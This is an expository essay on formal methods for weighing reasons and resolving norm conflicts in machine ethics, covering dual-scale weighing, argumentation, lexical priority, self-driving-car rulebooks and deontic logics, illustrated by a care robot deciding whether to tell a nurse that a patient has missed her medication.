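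Tucker (2020), in *The Dual Scale Model of Weighing Reasons*, gives each reason two weights. The justifying weight counts towards making an act permissible, and the requiring weight counts towards making the alternative forbidden. An act is permissible if its justifying weight is at least as great as the alternative's requiring weight. It is required if it is permissible and its requiring weight is greater than the alternative's justifying weight.

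In Adam's case, the dinner can have a justifying weight and a requiring weight of 4, while his tiredness has a justifying weight of 5 and a requiring weight of 0. Cooking is permissible because the dinner's justifying weight of 4 is at least the tiredness's requiring weight of 0. Not cooking is also permissible because the tiredness's justifying weight of 5 is at least the dinner's requiring weight of 4. If the visit itself has a weight of 10 of each kind, his tiredness can't excuse him from it, since 5 is less than 10. Unlike the minimum standard for acceptable options, this explains *why* Adam may skip the dinner. His own comfort can excuse him from helping without obliging him to rest.

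The two scales can also represent dilemmas. If the contradictory promises to Jones and Smith each have a requiring weight of 5 and a justifying weight of 0, keeping either one is forbidden, because its justifying weight is less than the other's requiring weight. A program can store this result without deriving a contradiction, although it still needs another rule to decide what to do.

Because of its extra freedom, a dual scale fails some principles that a single scale satisfies. In *Toward a Principle-Based Analysis of Dual-Scale Detachment*, de Wit, Knoks and van der Torre find three. One excludes dilemmas, and another, unanimity, implies that an act ought to be done whenever all the relevant reasons favour it. Tucker's example of eating a cookie shows why someone might reject unanimity. The pleasure makes eating the cookie permissible, but it would be strange to conclude that you have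 to eat it.

A designer without numerical weights can still distinguish a reason's power to require an action from its power to justify one. In *Beyond reasons and obligations*, Knoks and Streit analyse an example in which Alice and Bob are trapped in a collapsing building. You can easily save one of them, but you would lose your legs if you saved both. Each life provides a reason that can both require and justify an action, while keeping your legs provides a reason that can only justify one. None of these reasons is ranked above another.

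The method collects reasons one at a time, in every order that respects the ranking, and skips any that conflict with those already collected. This produces three results: save both people, save Alice and keep your legs, or save Bob and keep your legs. You *must* do whatever all the results share, which is to save at least one person. What you *ought* to do depends only on the requiring reasons, so you ought to save both. This reproduces the difference between "ought" and "have to" in the case of Mary's cat without thresholds.

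### Options as arguments

When there are more than two options, Tucker uses a tournament, in which an option is permissible only if it is permissible when compared with each alternative. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) connects this idea to formal argumentation, a field of AI that represents claims as arguments and conflicts as attacks between them. The paper treats each option as an argument that attacks any alternative it makes impermissible, so the permissible options are the ones that nothing attacks.

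In one of Tucker's cases, a child is stuck in a burning building. You can rescue her and suffer severe burns, stand by and watch, or go to a café to meet a friend, as you promised. Avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 and no requiring weight. The child's life has a weight of 100 on both scales, and the promise has 25.

| Comparison | Justifying weights | Requiring weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
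| café and watching | 25 and 0 | 25 and 0 | watching is impermissible |
| café and rescue | 525 and 100 | 25 and 100 | both are permissible |
| rescue and watching | 100 and 500 | 100 and 0 | both are permissible |

Going to the café attacks watching. There are no other attacks, so you may either rescue the child or go to the café. Your fear of burns would excuse watching if rescuing her were the only alternative, but it doesn't excuse breaking a promise that you could keep safely.

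No ranking that gives each option a single number can reproduce this by permitting only the highest. Rescue would have to tie with the café and with watching, so the café and watching would also tie with each other. Allowing options to tie when they are close, as with the hospital's rough scores, doesn't help much. If an option counts as better only when it leads by some fixed margin, rescue must rank between the café and watching, although it is surely the best thing you could do.

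The trouble arises because avoiding burns supports watching in one comparison but not in another. Yu and colleagues prove that the attacks form a consistent ordering, with at least one permissible option among finitely many, if three conditions hold. The reasons for an option must be the same in every comparison, and so must their weights. The third condition is that no reason has any requiring weight, or all have more justifying than requiring weight, or all have equal amounts of both.

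The tournament gives the same ranking as penalty logic if each norm's penalty serves as both its requiring weight and its justifying weight, and a norm counts as a reason for an outcome that obeys it whenever the alternative breaks it. For example, w2 makes w3 impermissible because the reminder norm has a requiring weight of 5 and the confidentiality norm has a justifying weight of 2. In general, one outcome attacks another exactly when its total penalty is lower, since violations shared by both outcomes add the same amount to each total.

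When several options are permissible, Yu and colleagues propose choosing the most strongly permitted one, meaning the one whose justifying weight exceeds the opposing requiring weight by the most. In their example, a judge is deciding custody of a child. The child's stronger bond with the father has a justifying weight of 7 and a requiring weight of 3, while the better school near the mother's home has 6 and 2. Both parents are permissible choices. The father's margin is 7 − 2 = 5 and the mother's is 6 − 3 = 3, so the judge should choose the father.

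The tie-breaker is a poor guide when one option goes beyond duty. Going to the café has a margin of 525 − 100 = 425, while rescuing the child has only 100 − 25 = 75. A robot that advised people by this rule would recommend going to the café. The margin measures how secure the permission is, which helps a judge who has to defend a decision, but it doesn't measure how good the option is.

### Putting the weights on facts

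Some designers don't want to decide in advance whether autonomy matters more than health. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts weights only on the facts of a case. It treats ethical principles as assumptions that a program can accept or reject, and uses fixed rules to connect them with actions.

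Their example is another care robot, whose patient refuses her medicine. The principle of beneficence, together with the risk to her health, supports giving it to her. The principle of respect for autonomy, together with her refusal, supports not giving it. The risk has a weight of 7 out of 10 and her refusal 9. The program then works in four steps:

1. Each principle leads to an action, and each action conflicts with the other principle. Giving the medicine despite her refusal violates autonomy, and withholding it despite the risk violates beneficence.
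2. The weight of an attack is the smallest weight among the facts behind it. Both attacks involve the risk and the refusal, so both weigh 7.
3. The user sets an inconsistency budget, the largest weight of an attack that the program may ignore. With a budget of 0, the program finds two coherent positions, one for each principle.
4. With a budget of at least 7, it also finds a position that accepts both principles at a cost of 7.

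Giving the medicine has a weight of 7 in every position that supports it, and withholding it has a weight of 9. Baldi and colleagues conclude that the program slightly favours withholding it, though a human operator can decide otherwise. This recommendation comes from comparing the two actions directly, because the attacks are equally strong and can't produce it.

That comparison assumes that a risk of 7 and a refusal of 9 are on the same scale, although one measures danger and the other reluctance. Leaving the principles unweighted in this comparison also treats them as equally important, so a refusal with a strength of 10 can never be outweighed, even if the patient will die without the medicine. A hospital might endorse that policy, but it should adopt it deliberately.

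The patient also has reduced mental capacity, which the example rates at 8 out of 10. The program treats this only as increasing the risk to her. A doctor might think it also makes her refusal count for less. If it reduced the weight of the refusal from 9 to 6, the recommendation would change.

### Weights that change with the context

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks that such effects undermine the whole image of weighing reasons. He objects that the "kitchen scale" model gives every reason a fixed weight, just as butter weighs the same whatever you combine it with. Dancy is a holist, which means he thinks a fact can be a strong reason in one context and a weak one, or none at all, in another. For example, a promise normally gives you a reason to keep it, but perhaps not if someone forced you to make it.

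In *A Holist Balance Scale* (2022), Tucker accepts holism but denies that it refutes the model. Even physical weight depends on context, since a phone weighs less in space than on Earth. He distinguishes a reason's *default* weight, which it has apart from any context, from its *embedded* weight, which it has in a particular case. Some features of the context switch a reason on or off, and others strengthen or weaken it. In the medication case, the patient's reduced capacity would reduce the weight of her refusal. One works out the embedded weights before putting them on the scale.

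A well-known example raises another difficulty for adding the weights. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go running, but running in hot rain may be more pleasant than running in either alone. Knoks and van der Torre note that anyone who takes this at face value has to reject unanimity and polarity monotony, because two reasons against running combine into a reason for it. Tucker replies that heat and rain matter only because they make running unpleasant, so one should weigh the basic reason, discomfort, directly.

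Tucker adds that basic reasons can overlap too. "It would cause pain" and "it would cause severe pain" are both reasons not to shoot someone, but adding their full weights would count some of the pain twice. This is the same mistake as counting one breach of confidentiality against the robot three times. Tucker's rule is to count the overlap only once, just as one could find a phone's weight by adding the weights of its top 60 per cent and its bottom 60 per cent, then subtracting the weight of the middle 20 per cent.

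In Tucker's hardest case, helping Bert alone has a weight of 10 and so does helping Ernie alone, but helping both has a weight of only 18. He says each benefit reduces the other's weight to 9, so the weights still add up. That is consistent, but it makes the claim that weights add very hard to refute, because one can explain any total by adjusting the weights afterwards. The theory makes predictions only if someone specifies in advance which facts change which weights, and by how much.

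Holism also weakens the formal comparison of methods. If weights can change freely between contexts, almost none of the principles that Knoks and colleagues examine hold for any of their six methods. A robot designed to allow this could give a patient's refusal a weight of 9 today and 1 tomorrow, without any rule for the change.

When only finitely many features matter, penalty logic can already handle the changes. Suppose the penalty should be 10 for failing to remind only one of Anna and Ben, and 18 for failing to remind both. The designer can give "remind Anna" and "remind Ben" penalties of 8 each and add a norm to remind both, with a penalty of 2. The total is then 8 + 2 = 10 if one patient isn't reminded, and 8 + 8 + 2 = 18 if neither is. Similarly, the designer can give "remind her" a small penalty that always applies, and "if it is a heart pill, remind her" a large one.

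The list grows with every feature that can change a weight, and in the worst case it again needs a norm for nearly every outcome. Tucker thinks only a limited number of features can affect a reason's weight, because otherwise it would be misleading to speak of weight. Dancy disagrees. If he is right, no finite list of norms and penalties will be correct in every case, and the hospital will need a person to check the robot's weights in situations the list doesn't cover.

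## Handling conflicts between values

The single column of values in the care-robot table hides a conflict. Outcome w1 beats w2 by 10 points to 8, but it is not better in every respect. Splitting each value into a part for the patient's health and a part for her confidentiality brings out what the robot has to trade:

| Outcome | Health | Confidentiality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1: reminds her, doesn't tell the nurse | 6 | 4 | 10 |
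| w2: reminds her and tells the nurse | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| w3: only tells the nurse | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| w4: does neither | −4 | 4 | 0 |

In w2 the nurse can check that the patient has swallowed the pill, which adds 2 points of health. Telling the nurse loses 4 points of confidentiality, so on these figures the loss outweighs the gain. A doctor might weigh the two values differently, and some people will deny that anyone can weigh them against each other.

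### Weighing the two values

A designer can give confidentiality a weight k relative to health and add the parts. Outcome w1 is then worth 6 + 4k and w2 is worth 8, so w1 is better when k is above 0.5. The original table sets k to 1. Other weights give other rankings:

| Weight of confidentiality (k) | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| between 0 and 0.5 | w2, w1, w3, w4 |
| between 0.5 and 2.25 | w1, w2, w3, w4 |
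| between 2.25 and 3 | w1, w2, w4, w3 |
| above 3 | w1, w4, w2, w3 |

To choose between w1 and w2, the hospital only has to decide whether k is above 0.5, which is much easier than agreeing on an exact figure. But two values of k that usually lead to the same choice can lead to different choices when the robot has fewer options. With k at 1 or at 2.5, the robot chooses w1 whenever it can. If the loudspeaker fails, the robot with k at 1 tells the nurse, while the robot with k at 2.5 does nothing and the patient goes without her medicine. Engineers who tested the two robots only with working loudspeakers would see no difference.

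A weighted sum also trades one value against another at the same rate in every situation. If k is 1, one point of confidentiality counts as much as one point of health, whether the patient is nearly well or close to death. Many people would refuse that trade when the patient is close to death, and some would refuse it in both cases.

### Putting one value first

Under lexical priority, a lower-ranked value counts only to break ties on a higher-ranked one. If health comes first, the robot chooses w2, which has the highest health value, 8. Confidentiality never matters in this case because no two outcomes tie on health. If confidentiality comes first, w1 and w4 tie at 4 points, and w1 ranks higher because it has the higher health value. This ordering also puts w4 above w2, so the robot would rather do nothing than remind the patient and tell the nurse.

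In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) use the example of a care robot to argue for ranking moral principles. The robot serves three hospital rooms, runs on a battery, and isn't told whether a request is for a glass of water or for resuscitation. Suppose it has enough power to resuscitate the patient in front of it but not to reach the charging station afterwards, and other emergencies are likely. Maximising expected utility can then mean leaving the patient to die and going to recharge. Baum and colleagues think the robot should save her, partly because nobody who saw it turn away would trust it again. They therefore sort moral principles into ranked classes, which constrain the robot's decisions whatever utilities its designers have set.

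The case is a good argument for hard constraints but a weak one for putting health first, since lives are at stake on both sides. If recharging would allow 1.6 later rescues on average, a robot that put the number of lives saved above everything else would recharge too. The robot would reach the answer Baum and colleagues want only if its top principle were about the patient who needs help *now*.

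People often express lexical priority by calling one value infinitely more important than another. Setting k to infinity does not work, because w1 and w4 would both have infinite value and health could no longer break the tie. A program should instead store a pair of numbers for each, (4, 6) for w1 and (4, −4) for w4, and compare the second numbers only if the first are equal.

With a fixed list of outcomes and no uncertainty, ordinary weights can reproduce a strict priority between values. Any k above 3 gives the same ranking as putting confidentiality first, and any positive k below 0.5 gives the same ranking as putting health first. In general, the weight of the first value has to exceed the largest gap on the second value divided by the smallest gap on the first, which for confidentiality is 12/4 = 3. When the robot compares expected values, gaps on the first value can be arbitrarily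 small, so no finite weight is large enough for every case.

Pairs, unlike infinite penalties, let the robot distinguish a small risk of a breach from a large one. A one-in-a-million risk of losing 4 points of confidentiality is an expected loss of 0.000004 points, and a 50 per cent risk is an expected loss of 2. But if confidentiality comes first, avoiding even the smaller loss still takes priority over avoiding any loss of health.

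The standard objection to lexical priority is that a trivial gain on the first value outweighs any loss on the second. Suppose the nurse's check were nearly useless, so that w2 had a health value of 6.01. A robot that put health first would still breach the patient's confidentiality to gain a hundredth of a point of health. Measuring health more precisely makes this worse, because confidentiality counts only when two outcomes tie on health, and ties become less frequent.

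If the robot ignores small differences in health, its preferences can form a cycle. Suppose it ignores differences of up to 3 points and decides those cases by confidentiality. Plans A, B and C have health values of 8, 6 and 4 and confidentiality values of 0, 2 and 4. The robot prefers B to A and C to B, because each pair differs by only 2 points in health and the preferred plan has better confidentiality. But it prefers A to C, because their 4-point difference in health is too large to ignore.

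A floor works better. The top rule counts only how far health falls below 5, confidentiality comes next, and the rest of health breaks any remaining ties. Only w4 falls below the floor. Among the others, w1 has the best confidentiality, and w2 beats w3 on health. This gives the original ranking, w1, w2, w3, w4, without any exchange rate. The objection still applies below the floor, where the robot would breach confidentiality to raise health from 4.98 to 4.99, but absolute priority is easier to accept there because the patient is already in poor health.

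### Leaving some outcomes unranked

Philosophers call values incommensurable if they have no common measure. A designer who thinks this about health and confidentiality can rank one outcome above another only if it is at least as good on both values and better on one. On this test, w1 ranks above w3 and w4, and w2 ranks above w3, but the other three pairs are unranked. No outcome ranks above w1 or w2, so the robot may choose either. It ought to remind the patient, because it does so in both outcomes, but it may choose whether to tell the nurse.

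This policy is too permissive when the loudspeaker fails. Outcome w3 is far better for the patient's health and w4 is better for her confidentiality, so the policy permits the robot to do nothing. The hospital can avoid this without settling on a single weight. If everyone agrees that k lies between 0.4 and 2, the robot can rank two outcomes whenever every weight in that range gives the same order. It then ranks w2 and w3 above w4, and only the pair w1 and w2 remains unranked.

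Being unranked is different from being tied. Suppose the robot can also bring a glass of water, which raises the health value of w1 to 6.1. If w1 and w2 were tied, as they are when k is exactly 0.5, the water would make w1 better than w2. When k ranges from 0.4 to 2, the water does not make w1 better than w2, because at k = 0.4 the improved w1 is worth 7.7 and w2 is worth 8.

The robot can choose between unranked outcomes at random, follow a house rule, or ask someone. If it asks, it should ask the patient, since asking the nurse would reveal the secret. It also needs to remember what it has already decided. Otherwise it could drop the plan with the water for w2, then drop w2 for plain w1. Each change is permissible on its own, but together they leave the patient with the same plan minus the water. A simple safeguard is to let the robot abandon a plan only for one it ranks higher.

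### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

Designers of self-driving cars face the same choices between weighing rules, ranking them and leaving them unranked. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a format used on nuTonomy's cars. A *rule* assigns each possible outcome a number for how badly it violates the rule, with 0 for full compliance. A *rulebook* is a finite set of rules with a priority order, which may leave some rules unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that y violates more than x does.

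Measuring how badly a rule is broken lets a car choose between options when it has to break one. If a speed limit returned only "obeyed" or "broken", a car that was already speeding would get the same result whether or not it slowed down, so the rule can measure how long the car stays above 45 km/h. Similarly, a rule against collisions can measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a pedestrian still brakes. No option is ruled out as infeasible, because the car has to choose the least catastrophic one even when all of them are catastrophic.

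In one example, a car approaches an obstacle. It can stop behind it (path a), squeeze past within its lane (b), or leave its lane and pass at a safe distance on a shorter (c) or longer route (d). Not getting stuck has the highest priority and taking a short route has the lowest. The rules about keeping in lane and keeping clear of obstacles fall in between, with no priority between them. This ranks b, c and d above a, and c above d, but leaves b unranked against c and d. The full ranking, from best to worst, becomes b, c, d, a if lane keeping takes priority over clearance, and c, d, b, a if clearance takes priority.

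The care robot's policies all fit this format, with one rule for lost health and one for lost confidentiality. Ranking the rules gives lexical priority, and leaving them unranked gives the partial order on outcomes. If the rules have *equal* priority, the designer may merge them into a weighted sum. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) also distinguishes having equal priority from being unranked. Any rule that outranks one of two equal rules also outranks the other, but this need not hold for unranked rules.

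Censi and colleagues prove that adding a priority between rules, merging equal rules, or adding a new rule below all the others never reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. A hospital could therefore add "save battery power" at the bottom without rechecking the whole rulebook, but a new rule at the top could reverse any existing strict preference.

Two values may be unranked in a rulebook only because nobody has decided their order yet, so the missing ranking does not show that they have no common measure. The planning software needs a complete order, so developers add priorities until they have one. Censi and colleagues would like national regulations, based on public debate, to settle the main conflicts, but developers would still settle the rest.

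The objection about trivial gains also applies to rulebooks. In another example, a car will either hit an object in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. The rule against collisions for which the car is at fault ranks above the rule against other collisions, so the car stays in its lane. Under the same ranking, a car would choose a violent crash that was someone else's fault over being at fault for a scratch. As with the care robot, the top rule needs a minimum threshold so that it applies only to serious collisions.

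### Keeping both duties

So far, the robot has resolved the conflict or treated it as a free choice. In multi-scale SDLD, the version that Gustafsson and colleagues built for dilemmas, both duties remain. Each value has its own scale, on which the robot calculates a duty's degree as before. A duty's overall degree is the *highest* it reaches on any scale.

On the health scale, the values 6, 8, 5 and −4 become 5/6, 1, 3/4 and 0. On the confidentiality scale, 4, 0, 0 and 4 become 1, 0, 0 and 1.

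| Claim | Degree by health | Degree by confidentiality | Overall degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| remind her | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| tell the nurse | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| do not tell the nurse | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| tell the nurse and do not tell her | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| remind her and do not tell the nurse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot has a duty to tell the nurse and a duty not to tell her, but no duty to do both, so it faces a dilemma without being obliged to do the impossible. Weakening still holds, and so does the ban on obligatory contradictions. Agglomeration fails even for duties that the robot can fulfil together. In the last row, reminding the patient and not telling the nurse are each obligatory, and w1 achieves both, but the combination has degree 0. This is because w2 is a perfect alternative to w1 on the health scale, and w4 is one on the confidentiality scale.

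Normalising each scale separately also distorts the degrees. The confidentiality values cover 4 points and the health values cover 12, but normalising gives both a range of 1. Silence lowers the health value by 2 of its 12 points, so the duty to tell has degree 1/6. Telling lowers the confidentiality value by all 4 points, so the duty not to tell has degree 1, six times as much, although the loss is only twice as large in the original points. If the hospital had valued confidentiality at 0.04 instead of 4, the duty not to tell would still have degree 1. But if the robot could also announce the diagnosis over its loudspeaker, with a confidentiality value of −16, the range would grow to 20 points and the degree of the duty not to tell the nurse would fall to 4/20 = 0.2.

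If the values really are incommensurable, there is no fact about whether 4 points of one are more than 2 points of the other, so the degrees cannot misrepresent it. But then a robot must not compare 1 with 1/6 when it decides what to do, and even picking the highest degree on any scale is such a comparison. A designer who takes incommensurability seriously should store one degree per value and use the overall figure only to check whether a duty exists.

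### How two opposed duties make everything obligatory

Keeping both duties is much harder in an ordinary modal logic. The graded derivation of deontic explosion used weakening and agglomeration, but axiom K and necessitation are enough. Let q be any claim at all, such as "the robot knocks the patient over":

1. Ot and O¬t are the two opposed duties.
2. t → (¬t → q) is a tautology, because a contradiction implies everything.
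3. O(t → (¬t → q)), by necessitation.
4. O(¬t → q), from lines 1 and 3 by K.
5. Oq, from lines 1 and 4 by K.

This proof does not use axiom D. Every normal modal logic has K and necessitation, so a designer who wants to represent conflicts must either use a logic outside that family or keep the conflict out of the obligations.

Any replacement should still support some ordinary reasoning. In Horty's standard example, Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative national service, and he ought not to fight in the army. It seems to follow that he ought to perform alternative service. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* adopts three requirements from Lou Goble's survey of such logics: they should treat conflicts as consistent, avoid explosion, and explain why arguments like Smith's seem valid.

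### What each repair gives up

In *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, Goble (2003) gives up agglomeration and axiom D and calls the resulting logic P. It keeps weakening, makes tautologies obligatory and rules out obligatory contradictions. In his semantics, Op is true if there is a world where p holds and no world at least as good where p fails. If every two worlds are comparable, this gives SDL. If some are not, opposed duties can both hold. In the ranking where w1 and w2 are the only two worlds not ranked against each other, no other world is as good as either. The robot therefore ought to tell the nurse, because of w2, and ought not to, because of w1. Earlier, the same ranking gave the robot a free choice because only what holds in both w1 and w2 counted as obligatory.

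Unlike multi-scale SDLD, this single ranking also makes "remind the patient without telling the nurse" obligatory, since that is what happens in w1. But neither P nor multi-scale SDLD validates Smith's argument. On the robot's two scales, the premises "either tell the nurse, or remind the patient without telling the nurse" and "do not tell the nurse" both have degree 1, while the conclusion "remind the patient without telling the nurse" has degree 0.

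*Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part II* (Goble, 2004) uses several rankings at once, one for each normative standard. *Multiplex semantics for deontic logic* distinguishes an indefinite "ought", for what at least one standard requires, from a core "ought", for what all of them require. The health standard requires the robot to remind the patient and tell the nurse, while the confidentiality standard requires it not to tell the nurse. Reminding, telling and not telling are therefore all duties in the indefinite sense. The only substantial duty in the core sense is not to tell the nurse without also reminding the patient, which the robot can fulfil by doing nothing. The core "ought" is thus too weak to guide the robot on its own. One can also rank the standards themselves, which brings back a form of priority.

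Another logic, BDL, keeps agglomeration and gives up most of weakening. It allows the step from "ought p and q" to "ought p", but not from "ought p" to "ought p or q", which blocks the explosion. A separate axiom yields Smith's conclusion by making p obligatory whenever "p or q" and ¬q are both obligatory. Of the twelve logics with revised axioms that Goble surveyed, only BDL and a close variant meet all three requirements.

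The drawback is that BDL combines Ot and O¬t into a duty to do the impossible. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* accepts such duties. In its example, a driver has to pay at a parking meter that takes only cash, after the government has banned cash payments. He will break a norm whatever he does, and nobody should punish him for it, but the norms remain in force and a program should report the conflict to the people who write them. Accepting impossible duties makes sense for a legal database, but a planner that acts on its duties must filter out the impossible ones first.

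Paraconsistent logics keep both weakening and agglomeration for obligations and instead drop the rule that a contradiction implies everything. This requires dropping either the step from p to "p or q" or the step from "p or q" and ¬p to q. Most drop the second, which makes Smith's argument hard to recover. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* drops the first, partly because a program that applied that step to a database would add new entries forever.

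The two-phase logic of van der Torre and Tan lets a proof combine duties and then weaken the result, but not weaken a duty and then combine it with others. Smith's argument follows the permitted order, but the explosion does not, because it starts by weakening "tell the nurse" to "tell the nurse or knock the patient over". Goble objected that nothing about obligation explains why the order should matter. Adaptive logics have a clearer rationale. They treat conflicts as abnormalities, list them separately during the proof, and adjust which inferences are allowed as conflicts are found.

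| Approach | What it gives up | Smith's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Goble's logic P | agglomeration and D | fails |
| BDL | most of weakening, D, necessitation, the ban on impossible duties | holds |
| Paraconsistent logics | contradictions imply everything | usually hard to recover |
| Two-phase logic | free order of inferences | holds |

### Leaving the conflict among the norms

One can let norms conflict and derive obligations only after dealing with the conflict, without changing the logic of obligation. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) takes this view and keeps D for obligations. In the best-known version, Horty treats norms as defaults, rules that apply unless something defeats them, and gives some defaults priority over others.

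Suppose the robot has three defaults: remind the patient, tell the nurse, and do not tell the nurse. It collects as many as it can without contradiction, which gives two sets: "remind and tell" and "remind and do not tell". If not telling has priority over telling, only the second set remains. If neither has priority, a *cautious* reasoner accepts only the duty to remind, which follows from both sets. A *credulous* reasoner accepts whatever follows from at least one set, so it has a duty to tell and a duty not to tell, but no duty to do both. Within each set, weakening and agglomeration work as usual, and Smith's argument holds because his two norms can belong to the same set.

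This approach gives up monotonicity, the principle that new premises never cancel old conclusions. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) makes such reasoning easier to check by attaching to each proof step a record of what must and must not follow from the premises. Piazza and Sabatini defend credulous reasoning about norms because cautious reasoning would rule out too many viable obligations. Both kinds of reasoning are useful for a robot. Each set of duties represents a complete, defensible plan, so the robot should choose one set and follow it. A credulous list of duties drawn from different sets would require it both to send the message and not to send it.

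In *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, Dennis and Perea del Olmo implemented Horty's idea as a program and tried it on a medical case. Mrs A., who is 88, has severe anaemia that may come from stomach bleeding, and she could die without treatment. This danger supports a duty to treat her, but a refusal defeats it. The refusal does not count if she is not in her right mind, which the rules infer from the anaemia, unless a living will shows otherwise.

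If Mrs A. has said nothing, the program concludes that the doctor ought to obtain consent, examine her, treat her and consult her next of kin. If she refuses, its conclusions are the same, since her anaemia casts doubt on her refusal. If she has refused in a living will, it recommends nothing. The priorities are easy to read and need no numbers. However, the refusal in the living will is a "defeater", a rule that can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. It cancels the duty to treat her without creating a duty *not* to, so a doctor who ignored the living will would violate no obligation in the system.

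If two rules support opposed duties and neither rule has priority, the program derives neither duty. This avoids contradictions, but it makes a hard dilemma look like a situation in which nothing is at stake. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, point out that people keep adding exceptions and changing their minds, so an agent has to detect new conflicts as well as resolve them. A program that drops both duties should at least report that it has done so.

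### When the robot should apologise

An outweighed duty can leave what philosophers call a moral remainder, such as regret or a new duty to explain, compensate or apologise. Whether a logic can represent this remainder depends on how it treats the conflict. *A Realistic View on Normative Conflicts* (Glavaničová and Pascucci, 2020) compares four treatments of an act that one source of norms requires and another forbids, such as Antigone's burial of her brother, which the gods demand and the king prohibits. Existing systems classify the act as forbidden, obligatory or neutral. The paper's own system classifies it as conflicting unless someone has ranked the two sources.

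The case of Richard illustrates an objection to treating conflicts as neutral. Richard can usually walk through the centre of Bayreuth or not, as he pleases. If he has promised his friends to be there at three and his supervisor to be at the university at the same time, he is no longer in that carefree position. A system that calls both situations neutral gives him no reason to apologise or to manage his promises better. If both promises belong to one source, he has to revise that source or add a rule for its internal conflicts, whereas if they belong to two, he has to rank the sources.

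However, a care robot should not apologise for everything it gives up. If the patient agreed that the robot could tell the nurse, it has not breached her confidentiality and owes her no apology. An exception such as this cancels the duty, whereas a duty that conflicts with another remains in force. Reasons that can justify an act but never require it also leave no remainder. On Tucker's dual scale, Adam's tiredness is such a reason, so it leaves no remainder if he cooks dinner for his friend anyway.

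If the robot puts health first and tells the nurse without the patient's permission, it still breaches its duty of confidentiality, and the patient loses something she had a claim to. The robot should tell her what it shared and apologise. The duty to apologise can be written as the conditional obligation O(a|t ∧ ¬c), where a is "the robot apologises", t is "the robot tells the nurse" and c is "the patient has consented". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* also treats apologising as a contrary-to-duty obligation.

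Repairing part of the loss is sometimes a better remainder than an apology. If the robot keeps quiet and chooses w1, it gives up the 2 points of health that the nurse's check would have added. It can recover some of them by returning an hour later to see whether the pill is gone, which will help the patient more than an apology.

The size of the remainder should depend on what the patient lost, not on how close the decision was. w2 beats w1 by 1.6 points if k is 0.1 and by only 0.4 if k is 0.4, but the nurse learns the same private fact in both cases. A robot that stores only weighted totals cannot work out the patient's loss later, so it should log the loss on each value separately. The log should also record whether the robot broke the duty through a fault or because another duty outweighed it. The patient may deserve an apology either way, but a fault needs repair, and if a conflict keeps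 recurring, the hospital should rank the two norms or write an exception.

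## Setting the weights

The care robot keeps quiet if k, the weight of confidentiality, is above 0.5, and tells the nurse if k is below 0.5. The figures so far have been stipulated, but a hospital has to get them by asking people, studying cases that experts have judged, or perhaps asking a language model.

### Which questions to ask

Different kinds of number need different questions:

| Number | Question | Answer that fits the example |
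|---|---|---|
| Rank of an outcome | Which of these two outcomes is better? | w2 is better than w3 |
| Value of an outcome | You can have w3 for certain or gamble on w1, with w4 if you lose. What chance of w1 would make the two equally good? | 50 per cent, which puts w3 halfway between w4 and w1 |
| Weight of one value against another | Of 100 patients, how many more would have to take their pill to justify telling the nurse about all 100? | 33, which makes k about 1 |
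| Penalty for breaking a norm | How many needless breaches of confidentiality are as bad as one missed reminder? | 2.5 |
| Degree of truth | What share of nurses would call a dose "missed" after ninety minutes? | 40 per cent |

Rankings are the easiest to obtain, because people only have to compare two things at a time. The gamble also measures differences in value, but the answers reflect people's attitudes to risk as well as their values. Someone who hates gambling will demand more than a 50 per cent chance of w1 before giving up w3, and the program will record w3 as better than that person thinks it is. If the hospital can count a sensor's past errors, it should use them to estimate the chance that the sensor is wrong instead of asking for anyone's opinion.

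The question about weights doesn't use points, because they mean nothing to a nurse. Suppose health is worth 8 points if the patient takes her pill and −4 if she does not. The health values in the table then imply that her chance of taking it is 100 per cent in w2, five in six in w1, three in four in w3 and zero in w4. One more patient in 100 taking the pill is worth 0.12 points of health per patient, and telling the nurse loses 4 points of confidentiality, so an answer of n patients means that k = 0.12n/4 = 0.03n. Telling the nurse as well as reminding the patient gets about 17 more patients in 100 to take the pill, so anyone whose answer is lower than 17 should prefer w2.

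"How important is confidentiality compared with health?" is a much worse question, because the answer depends on how much of each the person has in mind. Two people who both say "equally important" may be thinking of quite different breaches. It also helps to ask about a specific trade-off in both directions. If a doctor would tell the nurse to help 20 more patients at the expense of the secret, but would also give up helping 25 to keep it, her answers do not determine a single weight. The hospital can record a range for k, here 0.6 to 0.75, or ask her to reconsider. If she says that no number of patients would be enough, she is giving confidentiality strict priority, and a large k would misrepresent her view.

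### What survives a change of units

Suppose the hospital starts to record health on a finer scale, so that every health value is ten times as large. With k still at 1, w1 is now worth 60 + 4 = 64 and w2 is worth 80, so the robot tells the nurse, even though nobody has changed their mind about confidentiality. The weight k should have risen to 10 to match the new scale.

Other results do not depend on the units at all:

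| Result | Multiply health by 10 | Add 20 to every health value | Relabel health in any way that keeps the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome is better on both values | stays | stays | stays |
| Ranking under lexical priority, with known outcomes | stays | stays | stays |
| SDLD degrees, with a scale for each value | stay | stay | can change |
| Ranking by weighted sum, with k fixed | can change | stays | can change |
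| Ranking with a floor at 5 points of health | can change | can change | can change |

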